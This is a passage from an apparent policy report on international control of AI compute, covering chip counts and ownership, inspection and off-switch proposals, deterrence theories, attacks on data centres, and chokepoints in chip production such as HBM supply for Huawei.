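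Better accounting of chips does less to stop people from running a model than to stop them from training one. The 160,000 H100-equivalents missing in the earlier example would fill 20,000 servers of eight, and each server could run a copy of the model, however scattered the owners were. Keeping the weights of a dangerous model from getting out is much more practical, because once they are in circulation, a regime would have to find almost every server, including those of universities and small firms.

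### When is one copy enough?

A single server can do only a limited amount of work, however. Some of the most demanding results of 2026 came from very many AI agents, copies of a model that each work on part of a problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

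Agents running a copied model on the same server can share one set of weights, but each needs memory for its own work. If each needs 7 gigabytes, the 140 gigabytes left over on the server are enough for 20 agents. Running 10,000 at once would then take 500 servers with 4,000 chips, which would cost $136 million at the H100's release price. A single server could do the same 880,000 agent-hours of work in about five years. These are rough figures, and the true ones would be higher if OpenAI's model has more than a trillion parameters, which it may well have.

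One server is enough when the danger comes from knowledge or a single task. Advice on designing a pathogen may take only a few conversations. The longest attempts on AISI's simulated company network used 100 million tokens, which would take one server 28 hours at an assumed 1,000 tokens a second. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did on this kind of network, would need about 12 days on average to succeed once. That delay would not be much of an obstacle for a criminal group with one valuable target.

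Other capabilities depend on running a model at large scale. A government that wants to read a whole population's messages needs a lot of hardware, however good its model is. So does an attacker who wants to search thousands of programs for unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or a company that wants AI to do most of its research. Limits on chips can still restrain these actors after the weights have spread. The limits matter most for large states, which are the most likely to attempt these things.

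The line between the two groups will move as models become more efficient. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If the compute needed for a result like the Navier–Stokes proof fell as fast, the same job started a year from now would take one server six months to a year instead of five years.

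## Could the AI chips already installed be found and put out of use?

Chips that companies have already bought will keep working even if new production and sales stop. To limit the models others can train or the number of copies they can run, a regime would therefore have to find the existing chips and either supervise their use or put them out of use. Most would be easy to find because a few large companies own them, but a determined actor would need to keep back relatively few to get around the limits.

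### How many chips are there?

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Running them takes over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI later estimated that sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

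The total for late 2026 has to be extrapolated from earlier growth. Epoch AI found that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its newer data show slower growth, with the capacity added each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Starting from 20 million, these two rates give 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. The calculations below use 40 million.

At the slower rate, a regime that started a year later would have two and a half times as much compute to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more compute than all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025.

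### Who owns them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives each owner's share of the stock. The table applies these shares to a total of 20 million. The Chinese figure, 1.16 million, comes from Chip Briefing's *Weekly* and is up from 244,000 at the start of 2024.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | about 5 million |
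| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 46% | about 9.2 million |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% | about 1.2 million |
| Everyone else | about 23% | about 4.6 million |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated, with the five American hyperscalers' share rising from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025. The other owners include well-known firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, but also many smaller clouds, companies, universities and governments.

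China's share is less certain. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, which counts the chips that end up in each country, gives China about 10%, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 800,000 more than the ownership estimate, but the two methods measure different things, so the gap is not an estimate of smuggling. An inspector in China would still start with a total that is uncertain by that amount, which is roughly eleven times the number of chips in the Grok 4 calculation.

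Inspectors in China would also have more chips to find than the country's share of compute suggests, because China relies more on weaker chips. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

### What does the count leave out?

Epoch AI tracks dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so its data leave out smaller makers' chips and gaming graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and does perhaps a sixth as much of the arithmetic used in training. Gaming cards also lack the fast connections that let thousands of chips work together. They are poorly suited to training large models but good enough to run small ones, and Nvidia sells tens of millions of them a year.

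The count is also imprecise. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. Governments could get a more precise count by demanding the chip designers' records. Without those records, nobody would know the total well enough to tell whether inspectors had found 80% of the chips or 99%.

Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed, and that retirements make little difference while sales grow so fast. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and that Meta traced about 220 of those stops to faulty GPUs or their memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, at that rate the cluster would have lost only 9% of its chips in a year and half of them in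 a little over seven years.

Waiting for hidden chips to fail is a weak plan. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about 2,000-fold in seven years. Even if half the hidden chips had failed by then, the rest would be far more useful for reaching that capability than the whole stock is today.

### How would inspectors look for chips?

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that police and intelligence agencies in the member states work together to find existing chips. They would use sales records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of power use, inspections, tips from whistleblowers and public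 information such as satellite images.

Investigators could start with sales records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so customs data cover most of the trade. A chip designer knows how many chips it has delivered, but the buyer is often a company that assembles servers, and that company may sell through a reseller. Investigators would have to trace each batch through these companies to the final owner. If owners also had to declare what they hold and where, investigators could compare the declarations with the sales records and look into any differences.

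This should work well for companies like Microsoft and Google, which have auditors, shareholders and a lot to lose by lying. It would work less well for a small cloud company that went bankrupt in 2025 and sold its servers to any willing buyer.

Power use and satellite images reveal the large sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction. Together they account for about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so most chips are at sites that don't appear on any public map of giant data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located. A company may own data centres in many countries, and finding its chips would require getting the addresses from the company.

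Cooling and other equipment make a data centre draw roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A thousand H100s would need between one and two megawatts, about as much as a hospital, and an electricity company would have no particular reason to find that demand odd. Sixteen would need about as much as a few car chargers.

The MIRI plan relies on challenge inspections for undeclared sites. One state can demand such an inspection on another's territory at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for these inspections since 1997, but no member asked for one in its first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that could prove wrong, or to invite an inspection in return. Whistleblowers may be more useful, because a secret site with tens of thousands of chips needs electricians, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

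Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary scheme because some owners would refuse to take part, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also reject the argument that old chips can be ignored because new ones will soon outnumber them. They point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which adding monitored chips does not reduce.

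Accounting for nearly all AI chips would be difficult because some are spread across many smaller owners. Even if inspectors accounted for every chip belonging to the hyperscalers and to Chinese companies, which is a generous assumption, and for 95% of everyone else's, they would still miss about 1.2% of the world's compute, or some 480,000 H100-equivalents.

### What could sixteen chips do?

Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit would spare most small laboratories and hobbyists and keep the number of sites that inspectors have to visit manageable.

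If all 16 chips were H100s, they would complete about 4×10^23 FLOP in a year, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. They would take more than 14 years to match the training compute of Kimi K2.5. These figures assume, as in the Grok 4 calculation, that each chip averages 40% of its rated 1,979 trillion operations a second.

The MIRI plan would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Sixteen chips would need two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit makes the ban fairly hard to break. But they would reach 10^22 in nine days, so an owner could exceed that threshold without approval, using a legal number of chips and with no inspector on site.

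Better training methods would steadily weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so the number of chips that a regime can safely ignore has to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The regime would then have to monitor ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues oppose such monitoring and doubt that it is feasible, which is one reason their plan also restricts research into better training methods.

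An owner could also spread a project over many small sites. This is impractical for an ordinary training run because the chips must constantly exchange data, but researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) lets separate groups of chips train one model while sharing results only occasionally. If a hundred sites with 16 chips each could work together with no loss of efficiency, they would complete about 1.1×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice the training compute of Kimi K2.5. The chips would cost $50 million. In practice the sites would lose some efficiency, and each one could be discovered. Still, a rule of this kind would need to count an owner's total chips as well as those at any one site.

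### What could a hidden one percent do?

One percent of 40 million H100-equivalents is 400,000, about as many as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2024. At the same speed and 40% utilisation, they could perform 2.7×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4's. The MIRI plan's ban starts at less than a two-thousandth of that total.

If a state put all of these chips in one place, foreign intelligence services would almost certainly notice the site because of how much power it would need. Nvidia's B300, a common chip in 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and draws up to 1,400 watts. About 158,000 of them would make up the missing one percent, and the whole site would need around 440 megawatts, or 40% of the power capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle.

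Ten sites of 44 megawatts each would be harder to identify. Many ordinary data centres are that big, and from above, a building full of AI chips can look much like one full of web servers. Each site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's on its own in about six months. Medium-sized sites like these seem the most serious problem for inspectors, because they can train a strong model but are small enough to pass for ordinary data centres.

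Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They warned that this could change as governments realized how important AI is, and that such facilities could undermine the agreement. A government that expects a treaty in three years could use that time to hide chips.

### Supervision in monitored sites

The MIRI plan would require owners to move any chips that are found into monitored sites. The chips would not be destroyed and could keep running existing models. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first and would check whether the chips were running a model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking, so fewer inspectors would be needed and more uses could be allowed.

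Consolidation is the cheapest way to take chips out of a forbidden use, because owners keep their property and most of the income from it. It also makes violations clearer, because once the law requires every large group of chips to be at a registered address, a large group anywhere else is illegal, whatever the chips are being used for.

The weakness of this plan is that the chips still exist, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. The New Carlisle site, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s in mid-2026, could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in ten or eleven days. Other countries would have that long to find out, agree on a response and act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose the milder plan because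 it preserves the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

### Buying the chips

A government could also buy chips and scrap them or lock them away. At MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s, each costs about $31,000. Buying 20 million H100-equivalents, the total at the end of 2025, would cost $625 billion. Buying 40 million would cost $1.25 trillion, well above what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025.

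Those figures overestimate what owners paid for the chips, because newer chips supply more compute per dollar. Epoch AI's prices and quantities for the third quarter of 2025 work out to about $13,000 per H100-equivalent across all designers, so 40 million would cost about $520 billion. This excludes the servers, buildings and power connections that would stand idle. Owners who expect to earn more from a chip than they paid for it would also want more than its purchase price.

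A buyout makes more sense for the many owners who each hold a small number of chips. Paying $31,000 for each of the 400,000 missing H100-equivalents would cost about $12.5 billion, less than many technology companies spend on data centres in a year. A university or failed start-up with a few hundred ageing chips might be glad of the money, and each sale would give inspectors one fewer place to check.

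However, someone hiding chips for a secret project won't sell at any reasonable price. And unless governments also control new production, owners could spend the buyout money on better chips, so the programme would subsidise the growth it was meant to stop.

### Off-switches

If the chips had off-switches, inspectors would not need to visit them. A manufacturer could disable a chip by sending it a command over the internet. Alternatively, a chip could require a digital licence that expires after, say, a month, and slow down unless an authority renews it. The licence is harder to evade, because disconnecting the chip from the internet would not stop the licence from expiring. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that carry out a large training run only if several parties approve it, much as the codes on American nuclear weapons stop one person from arming them alone.

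Chips already in use were not built to be located or disabled, and an off-switch added now would mostly affect owners who cooperate. Makers could add some functions by updating the firmware, the basic software inside the chip, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install the update. They also note that methods of checking chips remotely are at an early stage and that owners could probably get around them as long as nobody knows where the chips are.

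New chips could be built with switches, and would soon provide most of the world's compute. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip sold from now on has a switch, chips without one would make up 40% of the total after a year and 16% after two. But about 40 million H100-equivalents without switches would remain, minus any that had broken down.

Chipmakers strongly object to built-in off switches. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip, the company published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* It argued that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Anyone who stole the keys could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as in AI laboratories. Nvidia has an equally serious commercial worry, because few foreign governments would want to depend on chips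 that Washington can turn off, and Huawei would use that concern to sell its own.

Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and they can turn off their own machines without a special switch. A government with the legal power to order a shutdown would only need to check that they had obeyed.

### Seizure

A state can seize chips on its own territory, as it seizes drugs or illegal weapons. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so seizing lawfully owned chips on a large scale could cost as much as buying them. Chips held in breach of a ban are easier to confiscate.

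Police can only seize chips that investigators have found, and a raid on one hidden site warns the owners of the others. They also have no authority to seize chips in another country. If that country's government protects the owner, the remaining options are pressure, such as sanctions, or force.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the threat of force can restrain the great powers without anyone having to find every chip. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power could accept a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival could gain a decisive military advantage or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and neither side would make the attempt because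 both would expect this.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of sabotage that runs from spying and covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To make this situation more stable, they recommend that states agree on what each step of the ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

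*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, a US policy research organisation, criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. This is closer to a preventive war, and a nuclear-armed victim might hit back. A government that doubts its rival would take that risk has little reason to stop its project.

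David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI plan, argued in a 2025 response that deterrence also needs a threshold both sides can recognise before it is too late. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the point at which AI systems take over AI research, but outsiders would find that hard to observe, and progress after it might be too fast for anyone to respond. By late 2026, AI was already writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, but no state had bombed a data centre in response. Either the great powers do not see this as the threshold, or the threat is weaker than the theory requires.

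Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge and that AI companies are so easy to spy on that a rival would probably learn of a major project. That seems right for the huge projects the theory is about, but it is much less reassuring about ten medium-sized sites.

The theory also applies better to some capabilities than to others. Threats might discourage a superpower from training a system far beyond today's models, but they could not stop it from using a few servers to run a model it has already copied. Terrorists have no large data centres to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, which is why they propose non-proliferation for such groups.

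### Attacks on data centres so far

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two of Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third data centre, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. Amazon confirmed that the strikes caused structural damage and power failures, and that putting out the fires caused water damage. It advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

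The attacks showed that large data centres are vulnerable even in well-defended countries. They also showed why work can continue after a building is damaged, since a customer with copies of its data in another region could carry on there. An AI developer can likewise keep copies of a half-trained model in several places and resume from the latest one if it can get enough chips. It would lose time and money, but it would lose the model only if the attacker destroyed every copy.

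American developers could recover from losing a site more easily than most. They have dozens of very large sites and several cloud companies to rent from, so they could move the project elsewhere. Chinese developers have fewer large sites, and export controls make their chips harder to replace. Each strike on a site might therefore set China back further than it would the United States, but a campaign of strikes would risk a war between nuclear powers.

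### The leader would have the most to give up

About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, and the share was 78% in the first half of 2026. The chips that are easiest to find and switch off are therefore mostly in the United States. The US government could use its own laws to bring most of the world's AI compute under supervision, without inspections abroad.

American officials most want to control the chips in China, but American inspectors could go there only with Beijing's consent, and Beijing is unlikely to give it unless the United States accepts inspections too. Supervising Google's data centres would do little to keep a capability from China, beyond stopping Google from renting capacity to the wrong customers. If the aim is to keep a capability from everyone, American companies would have to accept limits on hardware worth hundreds of billions of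 dollars.

The United States would also find it hard to prove its own compliance. One percent of the American share (72% of 40 million) is 288,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the number needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days. China would have to believe that American or Chinese inspectors had not missed even that one percent. One percent of China's share is 40,000, which could complete such a training run in six months.

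## Could all production of AI chips be brought under control?

Even after finding every installed chip, inspectors would soon have to start again if factories kept making new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chip designers together had sold by the end of 2025. Production would be easier to control in one respect, because new chips come from a small number of factories, while existing ones are in data centres all over the world.

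### From design to finished chip

Production begins with a design that lays out the billions of tiny switches, called transistors, that do the arithmetic. Nvidia leads in design, though most of the large American cloud companies now design their own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), TSMC manufactures the chips for all of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies).

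A fab then prints the design, one layer at a time, onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. In this step, called lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths give finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use 13.5 nanometres.

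Between exposures, other machines etch away material, add new layers and check for faults. The finished wafer holds dozens of large dies, each a rectangle of silicon with processor circuits on it. Memory companies make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connecting them with vertical wires. A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a base with thousands of short connections. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS, and IDC (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month.

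The table shows who leads each step. The design share comes from Tom's Hardware. The fabrication and memory shares come from Counterpoint Research (third quarter of 2026 for fabrication, second quarter for memory).

| Step | Leader | Home | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | about 70% of AI chips |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | all EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 75% of contract chipmaking |
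| HBM | SK Hynix | South Korea | 50% |
| HBM | Samsung | South Korea | 33% |
| HBM | Micron | United States | 18% |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | nearly all advanced AI chips |

TSMC's 75% share covers all contract chipmaking (making chips for other companies), including chips for cars and phones. Its share of AI chips is higher. Samsung is second in contract chipmaking with 6%, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, is third with 5%.

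### Why one step would be enough

A finished chip needs every one of these steps, so the scarcest input limits output. Huawei is the best example. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if it had HBM for every processor that Chinese fabs could supply, but no more than 300,000 with Chinese-made HBM alone. Whoever controls the HBM can therefore prevent more than 90% of that production without any influence over the fabs.

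Some controls would take effect faster than others. If HBM deliveries stopped, packaging would stop as soon as stocks ran out. If ASML stopped selling machines, those already in fabs would keep working for years, although they need spare parts and regular servicing. Controlling memory or the fabs would therefore be the better way to halt production quickly, while lithography controls would be better for stopping newcomers from building fabs.

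No single government controls any of these steps. ASML is Dutch, but its lenses come from the German company Zeiss and its EUV light sources from a subsidiary in California. South Korea has two of the three HBM makers and the United States has the third. TSMC's fabs are mostly in Taiwan and depend on Dutch, American and Japanese machines. The United States comes closest to having a veto, because its export rules also cover some foreign goods made with American technology, but it relies on allied governments to help enforce those rules.

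According to Patel and colleagues, American allies Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match new American controls on chipmaking equipment, or never match them, and Chinese companies order years' worth of machines in the meantime. The two countries also had no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country.

The American restrictions on HBM had a similar gap. The government announced them on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in between. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

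### What would control consist of?

A regime could limit how many chips the fabs make, track every chip they sell, require safeguards in each chip, or close the fabs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of the technology for such measures as high where no technical obstacle remains, medium where a lot of work is still needed, and low where there isn't even a working prototype.

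Limiting output would require inspectors in the fabs, which Barnett and colleagues grade as medium. Inspectors can easily count wafers, but many dies on a wafer have defects, and only the fab knows exactly how many work. If 70% of the dies for Nvidia's chips work and a fab reports 65%, it could hide about 7% of its output. That is 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year, more than 20 times what the Grok 4 calculation required. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the fab's figures with the memory makers'. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip needs eight stacks of HBM, so using the hidden dies would also require hiding millions of stacks, most of which come from other companies in another country.

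Tracking is further along, and Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to following shipments through manufacturers and distributors. The packaging company would record an identity number for each chip, the seller would report the buyer, and any later owner who resold it would report that too. Scher and colleagues want such a system to keep new chips from secretly leaving the monitored sites in their plan. Losing track of 1% of Nvidia's output in 2026 would leave 230,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

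Safeguards inside the chip, such as location checks or the licences discussed earlier, would still work after the paper trail ended. But an inspector would have to confirm that the fab had built them in correctly, and Barnett and colleagues give this kind of inspection a low grade. A manufacturer might also deliberately omit them from some chips. A rule that fabs may only make approved designs would be similarly hard to verify, since someone must check that billions of transistors match the approved plan.

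Closing a fab is the easiest measure to verify because a working fab uses a great deal of electricity and is visible to satellites. Rival states could each check for themselves that the fabs were idle, without inspecting anyone's computing. Barnett and colleagues propose a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They consider it feasible because the industry depends on a few dozen very large, very expensive and fragile factories. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build, and even a brief disturbance can spoil the wafers in it. TSMC estimated that an earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion, or roughly $160 million.

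Barnett and colleagues seem too optimistic in thinking that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or on research. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after four years the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now installed could do what 3.2 billion could do with today's methods. The delay would last for decades only if better methods also became much harder to find. Limits on compute might make them harder to find, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, but the installed chips are enough for a great many large experiments.

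### Would the producers agree?

Supporters of production controls can point out that advanced chips are in some ways harder to make than nuclear weapons. A state with enough uranium can build a bomb from an eighty-year-old design, but a state that defied a chip ban would have to master hundreds of specialised processes without foreign suppliers. Its chips would also be of limited use if they were ten years behind.

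The difficulty is political, because a moratorium on chips would cost the present producers most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, which gave the most powerful states a strong reason to support it. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and its customers kept asking for more. Many people in Taiwan also see TSMC as a reason for other countries to defend the island, and would be reluctant to close its most valuable fabs.

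Chipmakers would find a limit on output easier to accept than closure, because scarcity raises prices. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, found that during the current memory shortage CXMT, China's largest memory maker, shipped only 11% more memory in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but at prices about 57% higher. Its operating margin was around 70%, and Samsung's and Micron's were above 80%. Chipmakers might do very well under a cap, but their customers, including the American companies building data centres, would pay more. Any country outside the agreement could also make a fortune by expanding production.

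Barnett and colleagues suggest that one state could impose a moratorium by itself as a last resort. This would mean coercing other countries or attacking their fabs. If the United States shut down the allied supply chain without China's agreement, China would become the only country still making AI chips in quantity.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei designs about 80% of the AI chips that China produces, measured by computing power, so its output is a good guide to what the country could make on its own. Epoch AI estimated that output by multiplying the number of chips Huawei can make by the computing power of each one. Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch AI calculated the number of chips for 2026 by adding up the sources of memory and matching each to a chip that can use it.

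| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. But an Ascend 950 performs only about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while Nvidia's current chips perform several times as many as an H100. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, that share would be only 6%. The smuggling figures are very uncertain, as Epoch AI says, because they rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

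Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2027 and 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. Its estimate for 2028 was just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of its estimate for Nvidia. It started from SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity, which rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then allowed for defects and for five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, assigned Huawei 65% to 75% of the resulting supply, and added a small contribution from another Chinese company, XMC. It estimated Nvidia's output in a similar way, using Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

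The reason for the gap changes over the period. Epoch AI splits it into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute each gets from a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's supply of memory therefore catches up quickly, while Nvidia's processors pull further ahead. More memory alone would not bring Huawei level.

The 1% figure excludes the 950PR because it doesn't use HBM. If we add it to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 with memory from China. That is only a little over 2% of Nvidia's output, but about four times what Chinese HBM alone would allow.

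Epoch AI also tried assumptions more favourable to Huawei. If the company smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. If China's DRAM makers reached 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This would be at most 18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028, but nearly as much as all the world's chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

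### Processors from TSMC and SMIC

Until recently, Huawei depended on Taiwan for its processors. It got around American controls by ordering them through a shell company, and Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C chip needs two dies, so that was enough for up to 1.45 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026 and thought Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it.

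In this case, TSMC knew exactly how many dies it made and where it sent them, but not who the real customer was. A tracking system would therefore have to identify the buyer before production starts and compare each new design with those of blacklisted companies.

SMIC has since taken over most of the work. It has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers with DUV machines in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. This multipatterning is slower, costs more and creates more chances for errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at what the industry calls the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade.

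Defects are especially costly for AI chips because the dies are so large. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies without one falls exponentially with their area:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here Y is the yield, D the number of defects per square millimetre and A the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei reduced its AI dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, which by this formula would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies also do less computing, so Huawei gave up performance to get more working chips.

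Even so, SMIC can probably make more processors than Huawei has memory for. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and thought it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. Huawei is also building its own fabs. In 2024 it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

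### The memory bottleneck

CXMT is already a large company. Counterpoint Research estimates that it had 10% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, close to Micron's 385,000, but they think only about 30,000 of CXMT's monthly wafers will be for HBM.

One reason is that CXMT is still bad at making HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of its DRAM dies are good enough for HBM3, a generation the leading manufacturers have already moved beyond. About 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, where dies can crack, warp or fail to bond, so the overall yield is around 25%.

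The other reason is that ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as much memory per wafer as HBM and, during the shortage, a better profit. The prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing does not mention HBM. A purely commercial company would probably wait to make more HBM, but state investors own over 30% of CXMT, and Wang and colleagues assume the government will press it to increase HBM production in 2027 and 2028.

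Huawei meanwhile had stockpiled HBM to use. Chinese companies had collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the time the American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026, and it is unclear what will replace them. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Either Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high, or someone in China is making more HBM than they have disclosed.

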